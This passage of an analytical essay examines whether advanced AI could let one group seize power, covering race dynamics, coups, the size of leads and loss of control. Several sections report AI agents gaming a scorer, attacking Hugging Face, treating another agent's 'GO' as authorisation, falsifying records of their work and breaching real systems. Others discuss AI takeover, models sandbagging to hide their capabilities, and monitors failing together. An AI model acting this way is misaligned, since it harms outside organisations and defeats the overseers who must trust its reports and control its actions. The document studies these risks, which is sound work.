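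Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the race may cause a war, or everyone may lose control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that rivals would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They add that war could also start through misjudgment, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than stocks of planes and missiles, so two states might each go to war believing they would win.

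Rendall and colleagues also question whether the race exists. They see little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race. The United States has even let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that American talk of a race will provoke one. The public record can't rule out a secret Chinese programme, but one of that size would be hard to hide, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give.

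If China were less worried about AI dominance, war would be less likely, though someone in America could more easily pull far ahead. Rivals can only stop a bid for dominance if they believe it is a danger, but the more firmly they believe this, the more likely they are to start a war or a race of their own.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that states could still share methods for making AI do what its developers intend, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That would reduce the danger of AI escaping control, but not the danger of AI obeying the wrong person, which it might increase.

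### Could the leader reassure everyone else?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage anyway. Its rivals would be tempted to attack first, so it would want to convince them that it would never threaten their survival. Patell and Guest find this difficult for two reasons. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today would have to bind a country that had become far more powerful and might no longer care what others thought of it. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions might change, either because new leaders took over or because existing leaders discovered what they could now get away with.

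A simple model shows why ordinary promises fail. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Let *V* be what an aggressive state would gain by dominating the rival, and *m* what it would lose by breaking its word. An aggressive state will keep a promise of restraint only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 30, it will promise restraint, break the promise once it has the advantage, and gain a net 70.

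Spending money to show good faith works even worse. Once a state has spent the money, the loss no longer affects whether it attacks. An aggressive state also has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm, so it will pay at least as willingly as a restrained one.

Patell and Guest therefore look for investments that a state can recover only by behaving well. The United States might house a large share of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. It could use them remotely as long as it kept its word, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. More speculatively, the United States could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would then have to verify that it had no secret stock of ordinary weapons and that nobody could trigger the new ones by faking an attack.

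Measures available sooner are weaker. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, or give Congress more say over first strikes. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be enough under realistic conditions, because rivals will probably doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or would last. Rivals need only enough reassurance to decide against war.

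A coup would be an extreme type shift. A promise from Congress would do little to constrain a man who could ignore Congress, and he could rewrite a model's specification once he controlled the people who maintain it. Chips in a foreign country would be harder for him to recover, because he would have to seize them before the host could destroy them. But such measures are far more demanding politically, and Patell and Guest think today's United States would be very unlikely to agree to them.

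### Quick copying and slow adoption

The spread of technology could prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, even without government sabotage or restraint. The best-known account of why powerful AI might change the world slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factory owners, for example, gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned the factory floor and changed how people worked.

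An army might face the same delays. Even if an AI designed a much better drone in an afternoon, people would still have to test it, find suppliers for the motors, train crews and mechanics, and work out how to use it with the artillery. According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics similarly argue that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, but other scholars extend the comparison to it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than like a weapon. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed armed forces and found that its effects were broad and slow and depended on a country's wider industry. Katzke and Futerman conclude from Ding and Dafoe's study that a state can remain competitive without being at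 the technical frontier. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that would protect a nuclear deterrent.

People who think a single controller is possible have a good answer to the argument that institutions are slow. Institutions are slow largely because their people need training, persuasion and time, and the controller plans to do without them. The chief executive in Forethought's secret build-out scenario, for example, has no procurement office. He would still need factories, metals, electricity, physical tests and a first generation of robots. These needs would cause delays, but nobody can say with much confidence whether the delays would last months or decades.

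Slow adoption can hold back rivals as well as the leader. A country that steals the best model must fit it into its own army, and may do so more slowly than the country it stole from. It also needs chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's chips it could run only about a tenth as many copies, other things being equal. Ding and Dafoe's finding implies that countries with a strong industrial base have an advantage. This suggests that the spread of AI might protect China from an American ruler, or the United States from a Chinese one, but would do little for a small country such as Luxembourg. Several countries could also each end up with a single controller.

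### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The early American nuclear monopoly is one fairly close historical test of these arguments. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world.

The United States had few bombs at first. Figures the American government later declassified put the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. It reached about 170 by the end of 1949, after the Soviet test. The early bombs weighed nearly five tons each and took a team of 39 about two days to assemble, and only about 30 specially modified bombers could carry them.

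American atomic bombs could not have won a war by themselves. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or leave the Soviet army unable to advance into western Europe. The United States had also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to fewer than two million, and could not have occupied a country that large.

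In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from mining onwards. No state could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first, and the plan was never adopted.

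Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic weapons before it became a threat. Bertrand Russell made his proposals in the same years. President Truman never did this, and in 1950 he said publicly that his country did not believe in preventive war.

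The American nuclear monopoly didn't reliably frighten the Soviet Union. In June 1948 Stalin cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although none of them could carry atomic bombs, and the blockade lasted almost eleven months while aircraft supplied the city. Spies helped to shorten the monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed its designs to the Soviets, whose first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. They tested it in August 1949, although the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

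Some of this would probably apply to AI too. Spies would try to steal the leader's work, and the leader might overestimate its lead, as the CIA did. A breakthrough would also be of little use until somebody had turned it into enough usable weapons. A leader in AI would in some ways be worse off than the United States was then. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons and could hardly have reached the American plants that made plutonium. China and Russia have nuclear weapons now, and they could attack data centres over a network or with missiles.

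Other differences favour the leader. Advanced AI, unlike an atomic bomb, might help to produce more weapons by designing and running the factories, which might greatly shorten the years of scarcity that limited the United States. Drones and AI surveillance might also make it possible to patrol a conquered city and read its mail, which bombs can't do. And the American monopoly belonged to an elected president who had voters, allies and generals to consider and did not want another war, so Groves could recommend an attack in a memorandum but had no power to order one.

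## The case that the AI, not its owner, would end up in control

Someone who ruled through advanced AI would stay in power only as long as it obeyed him. He would constantly have to wonder whether it would, a worry President Truman never had about his atomic bombs. People who worry about misaligned AI think that at some point it would stop obeying, and that by then nobody would be left who could do anything about it.

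### Dismissing the people who could notice

Suppose a ruler orders his AI workforce to build 10,000 drones for the border. The factories build 12,000, and the extra 2,000 go to a warehouse and take orders only from the AI. In an ordinary army, a storekeeper might question the deliveries, or an auditor might notice that the factory had used too much metal. A ruler who has replaced these people with AI has only AI-written reports about what the AI is doing. By removing the staff who could have refused to help him seize power, he has also removed the people who could have warned him that the machines were disobeying.

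In Forethought's fictional example, Nathan Reeves replaced his research teams. After that, his only evidence that each new generation of AI served him came from the previous generation.

The AIs could also outnumber the people resisting them. According to Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the computers used to train the first AI with roughly human skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the American armed forces. People might already have put the copies in charge of drones and other military equipment. The copies could cause little trouble for years, then act together once they had a real chance of winning, as rebels often do.

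This would also undercut the hope that rival states will keep one another in check, which depends on China's AI fighting for China and America's for America. Cold Takes argues that if the AI systems cooperated with one another, it would hardly matter how many governments and companies owned them. But the essay deliberately assumes that AI systems would turn on people, and leaves the reasons for later.

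### Would advanced AI disobey?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that whoever built superintelligence with anything like today's methods would lose control of it, and that it would kill everyone, including its owner. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it behaves well in training, and it might behave well there without having the aims they intended.

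*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, similarly holds that developers have "no robust means to steer and control" such systems, and treats loss of control as the default outcome if superintelligence arrives soon. It compares four courses the world might take and rates the risks of each. An American national project that races ahead and takes control of AI worldwide is rated "high" for both loss of control and a lasting bad regime. Only an internationally agreed halt is rated "low" for loss of control. The ratings are two researchers' judgements, but they illustrate how one project can run both risks.

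If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it hardly matters who owns the first superintelligence. Their claim is difficult to test because it concerns systems far more capable than today's. The behaviour of current models, good or bad, doesn't show whether the claim is true.

Replies to Forethought's study included a milder claim, that an attempted coup would make AI takeover easier even if takeover isn't the default. The plotter has to trust AI with weapons and secrets, and he can't easily have people check on it, since most people would oppose what he is doing. He may also be in a hurry. A misaligned AI might therefore get control of an army through him when it could never have done so through a cautious defence ministry.

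The risk that a coup would hand power to the AI affects whether a human dictatorship could be the lesser evil. Suppose a dictatorship would destroy 10 per cent of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover without a coup is 30 per cent, the expected loss is 30 per cent, and a dictator who reliably ended the danger would reduce that loss to 10 per cent. But if the coup itself carried a 30 per cent chance of handing power to the AI, the expected loss would rise to 37 per cent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10).

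A misaligned AI that seized a country on someone's orders might still let him rule for a while, perhaps because foreign governments would rather deal with a human head of state. This weakens the objection that an AI which carried out a coup and then let him rule would have given good evidence that it does what people tell it, since he and everyone else might be unable to tell whether it was obedient or misaligned.

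### If developers solve the problem

Developers may well learn to make AI reliably obedient. That would reduce the danger from misaligned AI but increase the danger from a single controller, because a would-be dictator could rely on the AI to obey him.

| | Law restrains the controller | Nothing restrains the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI obeys reliably** | A government or company has a very powerful tool, and courts or officials can still block its orders | One person or group rules, and the machines carry out every order |
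| **The AI does not obey reliably** | Accidents happen and AI might still take over, but many people are in a position to notice and intervene | The ruler may lose power to his own machines, with few people left to warn him |

Better methods for making AI obey move the world up this table, but not to the left. That is a clear improvement for citizens who trust their courts, but it may make things worse for those whose president is about to ignore the courts.

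Developers could instead train AI to refuse to help with a coup, much as they already train models to refuse to help with bombs. Such an AI would sometimes disobey its owner. If it misunderstood what the law allowed and also resisted attempts to change its mind, people might never be able to correct it. But if the people in charge can always correct the AI, so can a dictator who takes charge. I know of no proposal that fully avoids both dangers, though some remedies help with both. An audit for hidden aims, for example, might find a secret loyalty to a company's chief executive as well as an aim that nobody intended.

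### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The most serious public case of AI agents going beyond their instructions happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit security flaws. It meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

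The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to cheat on the test. METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had misread the scoring rules, so the attack gained them nothing.

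In the July attack, one agent held back because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. If drones accepted orders from one another like this, their commander could lose control of them even if no drone planned to rule. Other agents in the attack did refuse to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

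OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it gives its customers. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. This is the incident's best evidence about obedience under ordinary conditions, and it is fairly encouraging, though it comes from the company itself. A ruler would need stronger assurance, because if one agent in a thousand still went wrong, a workforce of a million would contain a thousand such agents, and they could recruit others, as the agents did in July.

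The incident partly supports the worry about dismissing staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access about a month before a security alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call that day decided not to stop the evaluation. So human staff can miss things too. OpenAI says an automated monitor it already used elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. A ruler with good automated monitors might therefore need fewer people than the argument assumes, provided he could trust the monitors. But according to Axios, during the same weeks the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read credentials belonging to one of its security monitoring tools.

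None of this shows an intent to rule. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nobody has reported that they tried to keep power over anything after the test ended. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents did try to falsify records of their own work, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, but they were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

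That finding is limited because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, covered mainly one week of activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. False records would also misinform a ruler whether or not the AI intended to deceive him.

### Other tests that went wrong

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

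The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised this and continued. Mythos 5 suspected it, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and regards the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its explanation fits, since the models were doing their assigned task against real targets they should never have reached. Anthropic also warns that three cases are too few to conclude that newer models behave better.

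METR has collected 44 cases of large developers' agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or inventing results, according to The Decoder.

Staying within the bounds of an assignment is close to what a controller would need from an army. These cases suggest that current agents usually do this when the task is feasible and the safeguards are on, but are much less dependable when the task is very hard and the limits are weak. War involves many hard tasks and gives agents strong reasons to work around obstacles.

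### Can AI make other AI behave?

There is also some evidence against this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents correct other AI in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study involving Anthropic. Teams of five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked for up to 48 hours on one of ten failures, including deception, power seeking and cheating on tasks. They proposed training methods, tried them on small models and kept the ones that scored best. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

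To "mitigate" a failure here means to reduce it. The study measures the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the full system closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

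The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures that the humans worked on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. This trial matters more for the debate about control, because a controller would need a weaker AI to keep a stronger successor under control. The agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

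Whoever runs such a system also chooses what counts as a failure. One of the ten failures was complying with harmful requests, so the agents were partly training models to obey less. A would-be ruler could replace that test with a test of loyalty to himself.

The study covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the hardest part of the work can't be measured so directly, because nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to seize power and see what it does. Researchers have to infer its behaviour from indirect tests, and people often misjudge such inferences. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything.

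Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw. Suppose each of ten tests has a one-in-ten chance of missing a disobedient AI. If the tests fail independently, all ten will miss it in one case in ten billion, but if they all fail for the same reason, all ten will miss it in one case in ten. A controller who had dismissed his human researchers could consult only copies of one AI, which share their training and much of their data and so are likely to make the same errors.

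## Whether one group's lead could grow large enough

Even a perfectly obedient AI would not let its owner dominate rivals whose AI was nearly as good. The dispute is therefore about how far ahead the leader is and how quickly it could turn that lead into deployed weapons. Most published figures measure only the size of the lead.

### What six months would be worth

Suppose two countries design military drones, and one is six months ahead. At today's pace, its newest drone might fly a little further or resist jamming a little better. If AI made research ten times faster in both countries, roughly the speed-up that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers likely, a six-month lead would equal five years of research at today's pace. In the paper's replay of the twentieth century at ten times the speed, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of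 an atomic bomb. A country six months behind would discover fission when its rival had almost finished a bomb.

But the follower might not stay six months behind. If it lags because it has to wait for each new model before copying it, the delay could stay the same while progress speeds up, and the gap in capability would grow. If it lags because it has fewer chips, faster progress in both countries would shorten the delay. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives American models a lead of about seven months.

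A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that larger training runs, better algorithms and other refinements were together improving AI as if training compute grew more than 30-fold a year. At 30-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes ln 10 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months. If both sides sped up to 1,000-fold a year, a follower that was a tenfold increase behind would trail by four months instead of eight, but by this measure the gap in capability would be the same. A country short of chips falls further behind in capability only if the leader's progress speeds up more than its own, for instance because the leader automates AI research first.

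A lead in research also has to survive production:

lead in the field = lead in research + follower's building time − leader's building time

Suppose the leader finishes a drone design six months before a follower but needs 24 months to build 10,000 drones, while the follower has better factories and needs only 15. The follower's fleet is ready 21 months after the leader finishes its design, three months before the leader's fleet. During the leader's 24 months of production, rivals could also steal the design or sabotage the factories.

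### Small leads in public

On public tests, nobody has stayed far ahead for long since early 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Another model overtook it in February 2024, and first place changed hands 17 times between then and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median stay at the top during that period was about seven weeks, and the longest was just over three months.

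These figures count models, so they overstate how often one company overtook another. OpenAI's o3-pro, for example, outscored OpenAI's own o3. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The head of the leading American company has therefore usually been slightly ahead of his competitors, while someone who controlled all American AI would have been several months ahead of China.

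Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are also fairly close behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The newer figure may be too low, because Epoch AI equates it with a gap of 8 index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month and eight-month estimates probably differ because the best score rises in jumps.

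Test scores could exaggerate how useful open models are. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that recent ones such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have made Anthropic's models so profitable. By contrast, they say nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a stir in January 2025.

The lag is somewhat longer in hacking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model released four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one released seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. By October GLM-5.2 had a successor, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI estimated was six to seven months behind.

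AI can still improve a lot in a few months. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had observed. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April. This may be why CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, even though it was only months behind.

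### What the rankings miss

Public rankings can't include a model that only its developer has used. Epoch AI, for instance, ranks a model on its Epoch Capabilities Index only if it has results from at least four tests. As of April 2025, according to Forethought, no rule required companies to disclose what models they had not released could do. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch's researchers warn that open-weight models may lag by more than four months once unpublished models are counted.

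Suppose a company's best internal model is five months ahead of its best public one, and a rival's best public model is four months behind the company's. If the rival has no unreleased model, it is nine months behind. If its internal model is also five months ahead of its public one, the gap is still four months. Outsiders usually don't know how far either company's internal model is ahead of its public one. Forethought points out that a leader who wanted to hide their lead could also have a secretly loyal model deliberately do badly on tests.

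Developers also restrict some models they have announced. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use the models best able to exploit security flaws, which reserves the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos for selected users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by only two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, after which anyone could download the parameters.

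Registration is still far from the exclusive access that worries Forethought, since many organisations outside the companies can use the restricted models. But it lets two companies decide who gets them, and an executive who can exempt himself from the rules has an advantage that would not appear in public rankings.

### Has automated research sped things up?

A small lead would matter most if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, but found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic was measuring its own work, though a company trying to impress investors would have been unlikely to include the second finding.

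These two results are consistent. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining 74 per cent, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90 per cent of the working time. This simple model ignores extra experiments that cheap AI labour makes possible, but it shows why the share of research that AI leads could rise substantially before progress became explosive.

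Public scores don't show an explosion either. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen at a roughly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the new method sped up progress.

Researchers also have to learn from failed experiments, and AI may still be bad at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test, published in July, in which models repeatedly played a complex board game and showed little sign of learning from experience. A board game is only a proxy for laboratory research, and newer models may do better.

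### Chips, power, factories and tests

In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that predictions of sudden technological dominance pay too little attention to how hard the technology is to build. Such predictions often assume that once AI can design something, it will soon exist. Denain and Ho want forecasters to state what they assume AI can do and then work through the engineering. For an army of machines, this means examining the chips, power, factories and testing it would need.

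Chips limit how many AI workers the controller can run, and a shortage of them has already constrained China's developers. The head of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the weapons may need very little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. These models run on small computers roughly a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. A country that trails in language models can therefore still field capable drones. A lead in advanced AI would help mainly by producing better designs faster, which would matter much less if a rival's existing drones were good enough to stop an invasion.

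Electricity supply takes time to expand because power stations have to be built and connected to the grid. A controller could get electricity sooner by taking it from other users, but residents would notice if their city lost its supply to a data centre. More efficient AI would reduce this problem, though the factories would still need electricity.

Factories could be the largest source of delay, or the largest source of advantage if robots could build more robots. Suppose two countries start with the same number of robots, but one starts six months earlier. That country would have about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival if robot numbers doubled every year, and 64 times as many (2⁶) if they doubled every month. But if the rival were a large industrial country that started with a hundred times as many robots, it would still be ahead.

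Nobody has shown that robots can double their numbers in a month. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. But it concedes that building robots that can match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

*Tests* separate good designs from ones that only look good. A computer can simulate thousands of drone flights overnight, but simulation alone can't confirm that a new motor lasts 500 hours. Some delays are institutional, and a ruler could abolish them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of American regulators, who met to consider Pfizer's covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, perhaps partly because they had to give 15 days' public notice. But abolishing the notice period would not have sped up the trial.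 A foreign army's secret countermeasures are also hard to rehearse against, so a controller might not know whether his weapons worked until he attacked.

Together, these limits make it unlikely that a six-month lead at the present pace would produce a decisive force. They would be much less reassuring if robots already ran most factories, because the controlling group could switch existing production to weapons.

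### Capturing machines that others built

Hacking could avoid most of this delay. It would cut the leader's building time in the formula above to almost nothing, because someone else has already built and deployed the machines.

Some people think Claude Mythos has made certain kinds of coup more plausible, even if it could never run an army. According to Epoch AI, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. If AI can find flaws at this rate, a small group might be able to disrupt a government's communications at a crucial moment without recruiting many skilled hackers.

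But many of those disclosures probably came from defenders. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws before others exploited them. This helps protect against an attacker who gets a similar model later, but not against someone inside Anthropic or an official who can compel the company to grant access. It also leaves a private company to decide whose defences matter most, and plotters might try to infiltrate or pressure that company.

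Releasing a fix for a software flaw can also reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An army that updated its drones only every few months might stay vulnerable for much longer. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so an attacker wouldn't need a lead in AI, though defenders and rival plotters could use it too.

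Breaking into machines is much easier than commanding them. An attacker can cause disruption by shutting down a radio network for an hour, but to use 5,000 captured drones he has to send them coherent orders while their owners cut radio links, remove batteries and reinstall software. He also needs enough autonomous weapons to capture, and in April 2025 Forethought judged that militaries had too few for this kind of coup. Mythos is therefore good evidence that disruption is getting easier, but only weak evidence that someone could capture an army. Capturing one could quickly become easier if militaries automated their forces and relied on shared software.

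### Measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful missing figure is the gap between companies' best internal models. To measure it, outside evaluators would have to test each model when staff first used it, with enough access to detect deliberate underperformance. They could then report whether the leader was seven weeks or a year ahead, and whether followers were catching up or falling further behind as progress accelerated.

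They would also need to measure the pace itself. A sustained rise of 28 points a year in the best score on Epoch's index, instead of 14, would be better evidence of self-accelerating research than a rise in the share of work that Claude leads. The change might appear earlier in internal models. Repeating projects with and without AI would help show whether automation had caused it.

How far one group could pull ahead in weapons production depends mainly on how long it takes to get from a finished design to the ten-thousandth working weapon, how many people are needed to do it, and how quickly automated factories can double their output. A company that cut that time from two years to two months, with hardly any staff, would remove much of the delay that now protects its rivals.

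Defence ministries should test hacking more directly. They could let trusted teams use the strongest available models to try to take over a real fleet of unarmed drones while an alert crew tries to keep control. The ministries should count how many drones the attackers could fly, and for how long, separately from how many they could only ground.

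## Whether replacing soldiers removes a check on their commander

A president or general who already commands an army doesn't need to build or hack one, but his soldiers may refuse if he orders them to attack their own country. Forethought expects AI to remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers. How much of a check would be lost depends on how often soldiers refuse such orders and what their refusals achieve.

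### How soldiers refuse

Armies depend on obedience, but they leave a little room for judgement. Torges (2026) writes in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, that a unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees on the ground, stall on a reckless one, or openly refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". In military law, this means an order so plainly illegal that any ordinary soldier would recognise it as such, for example an order to shoot prisoners.

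Few bad orders are plainly unlawful, and a soldier who disobeys an order that a court later finds lawful can go to prison, so most resistance is quieter than open refusal. A colonel can ask for the order in writing, report that his lorries have no fuel, or stop on the wrong side of a river and wait for further instructions. Any of these delays can wreck a plan that depends on speed, and they are hard to punish.

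### Why each unit watches the others

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best move depends on what he expects the others to do, rather than as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. The book is based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. An officer in the middle of a coup usually can't tell whether it will succeed, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses the danger of picking the wrong side.

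Suppose a colonel dislikes a coup. He gains 2 points from following his conscience and standing by the government, and loses 10 if he ends up on the losing side. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*, his expected score is 2 − 10*q* from backing the government and −10(1 − *q*) from joining the plotters. The two are equal when *q* is 0.6, so above that he joins the coup even though he would rather see it fail.

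Plotters therefore try to shape what officers expect. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study, gives two of Singh's examples. In one, plotters capture a radio station and announce, without exaggerating too much, that the generals support them. In the other, they call the senior commanders together and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the rest privately preferred the old government. Higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, as Australian Outlook notes in its review of the book, perhaps partly because they have the authority to call such a meeting.

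Public refusals have the opposite effect. If the colonel hears on the radio that two brigades have refused to move, his *q* may fall from 70 per cent to 40 per cent, and he stays loyal even though his opinion of everyone involved is the same.

### Moscow, Seoul and Beijing

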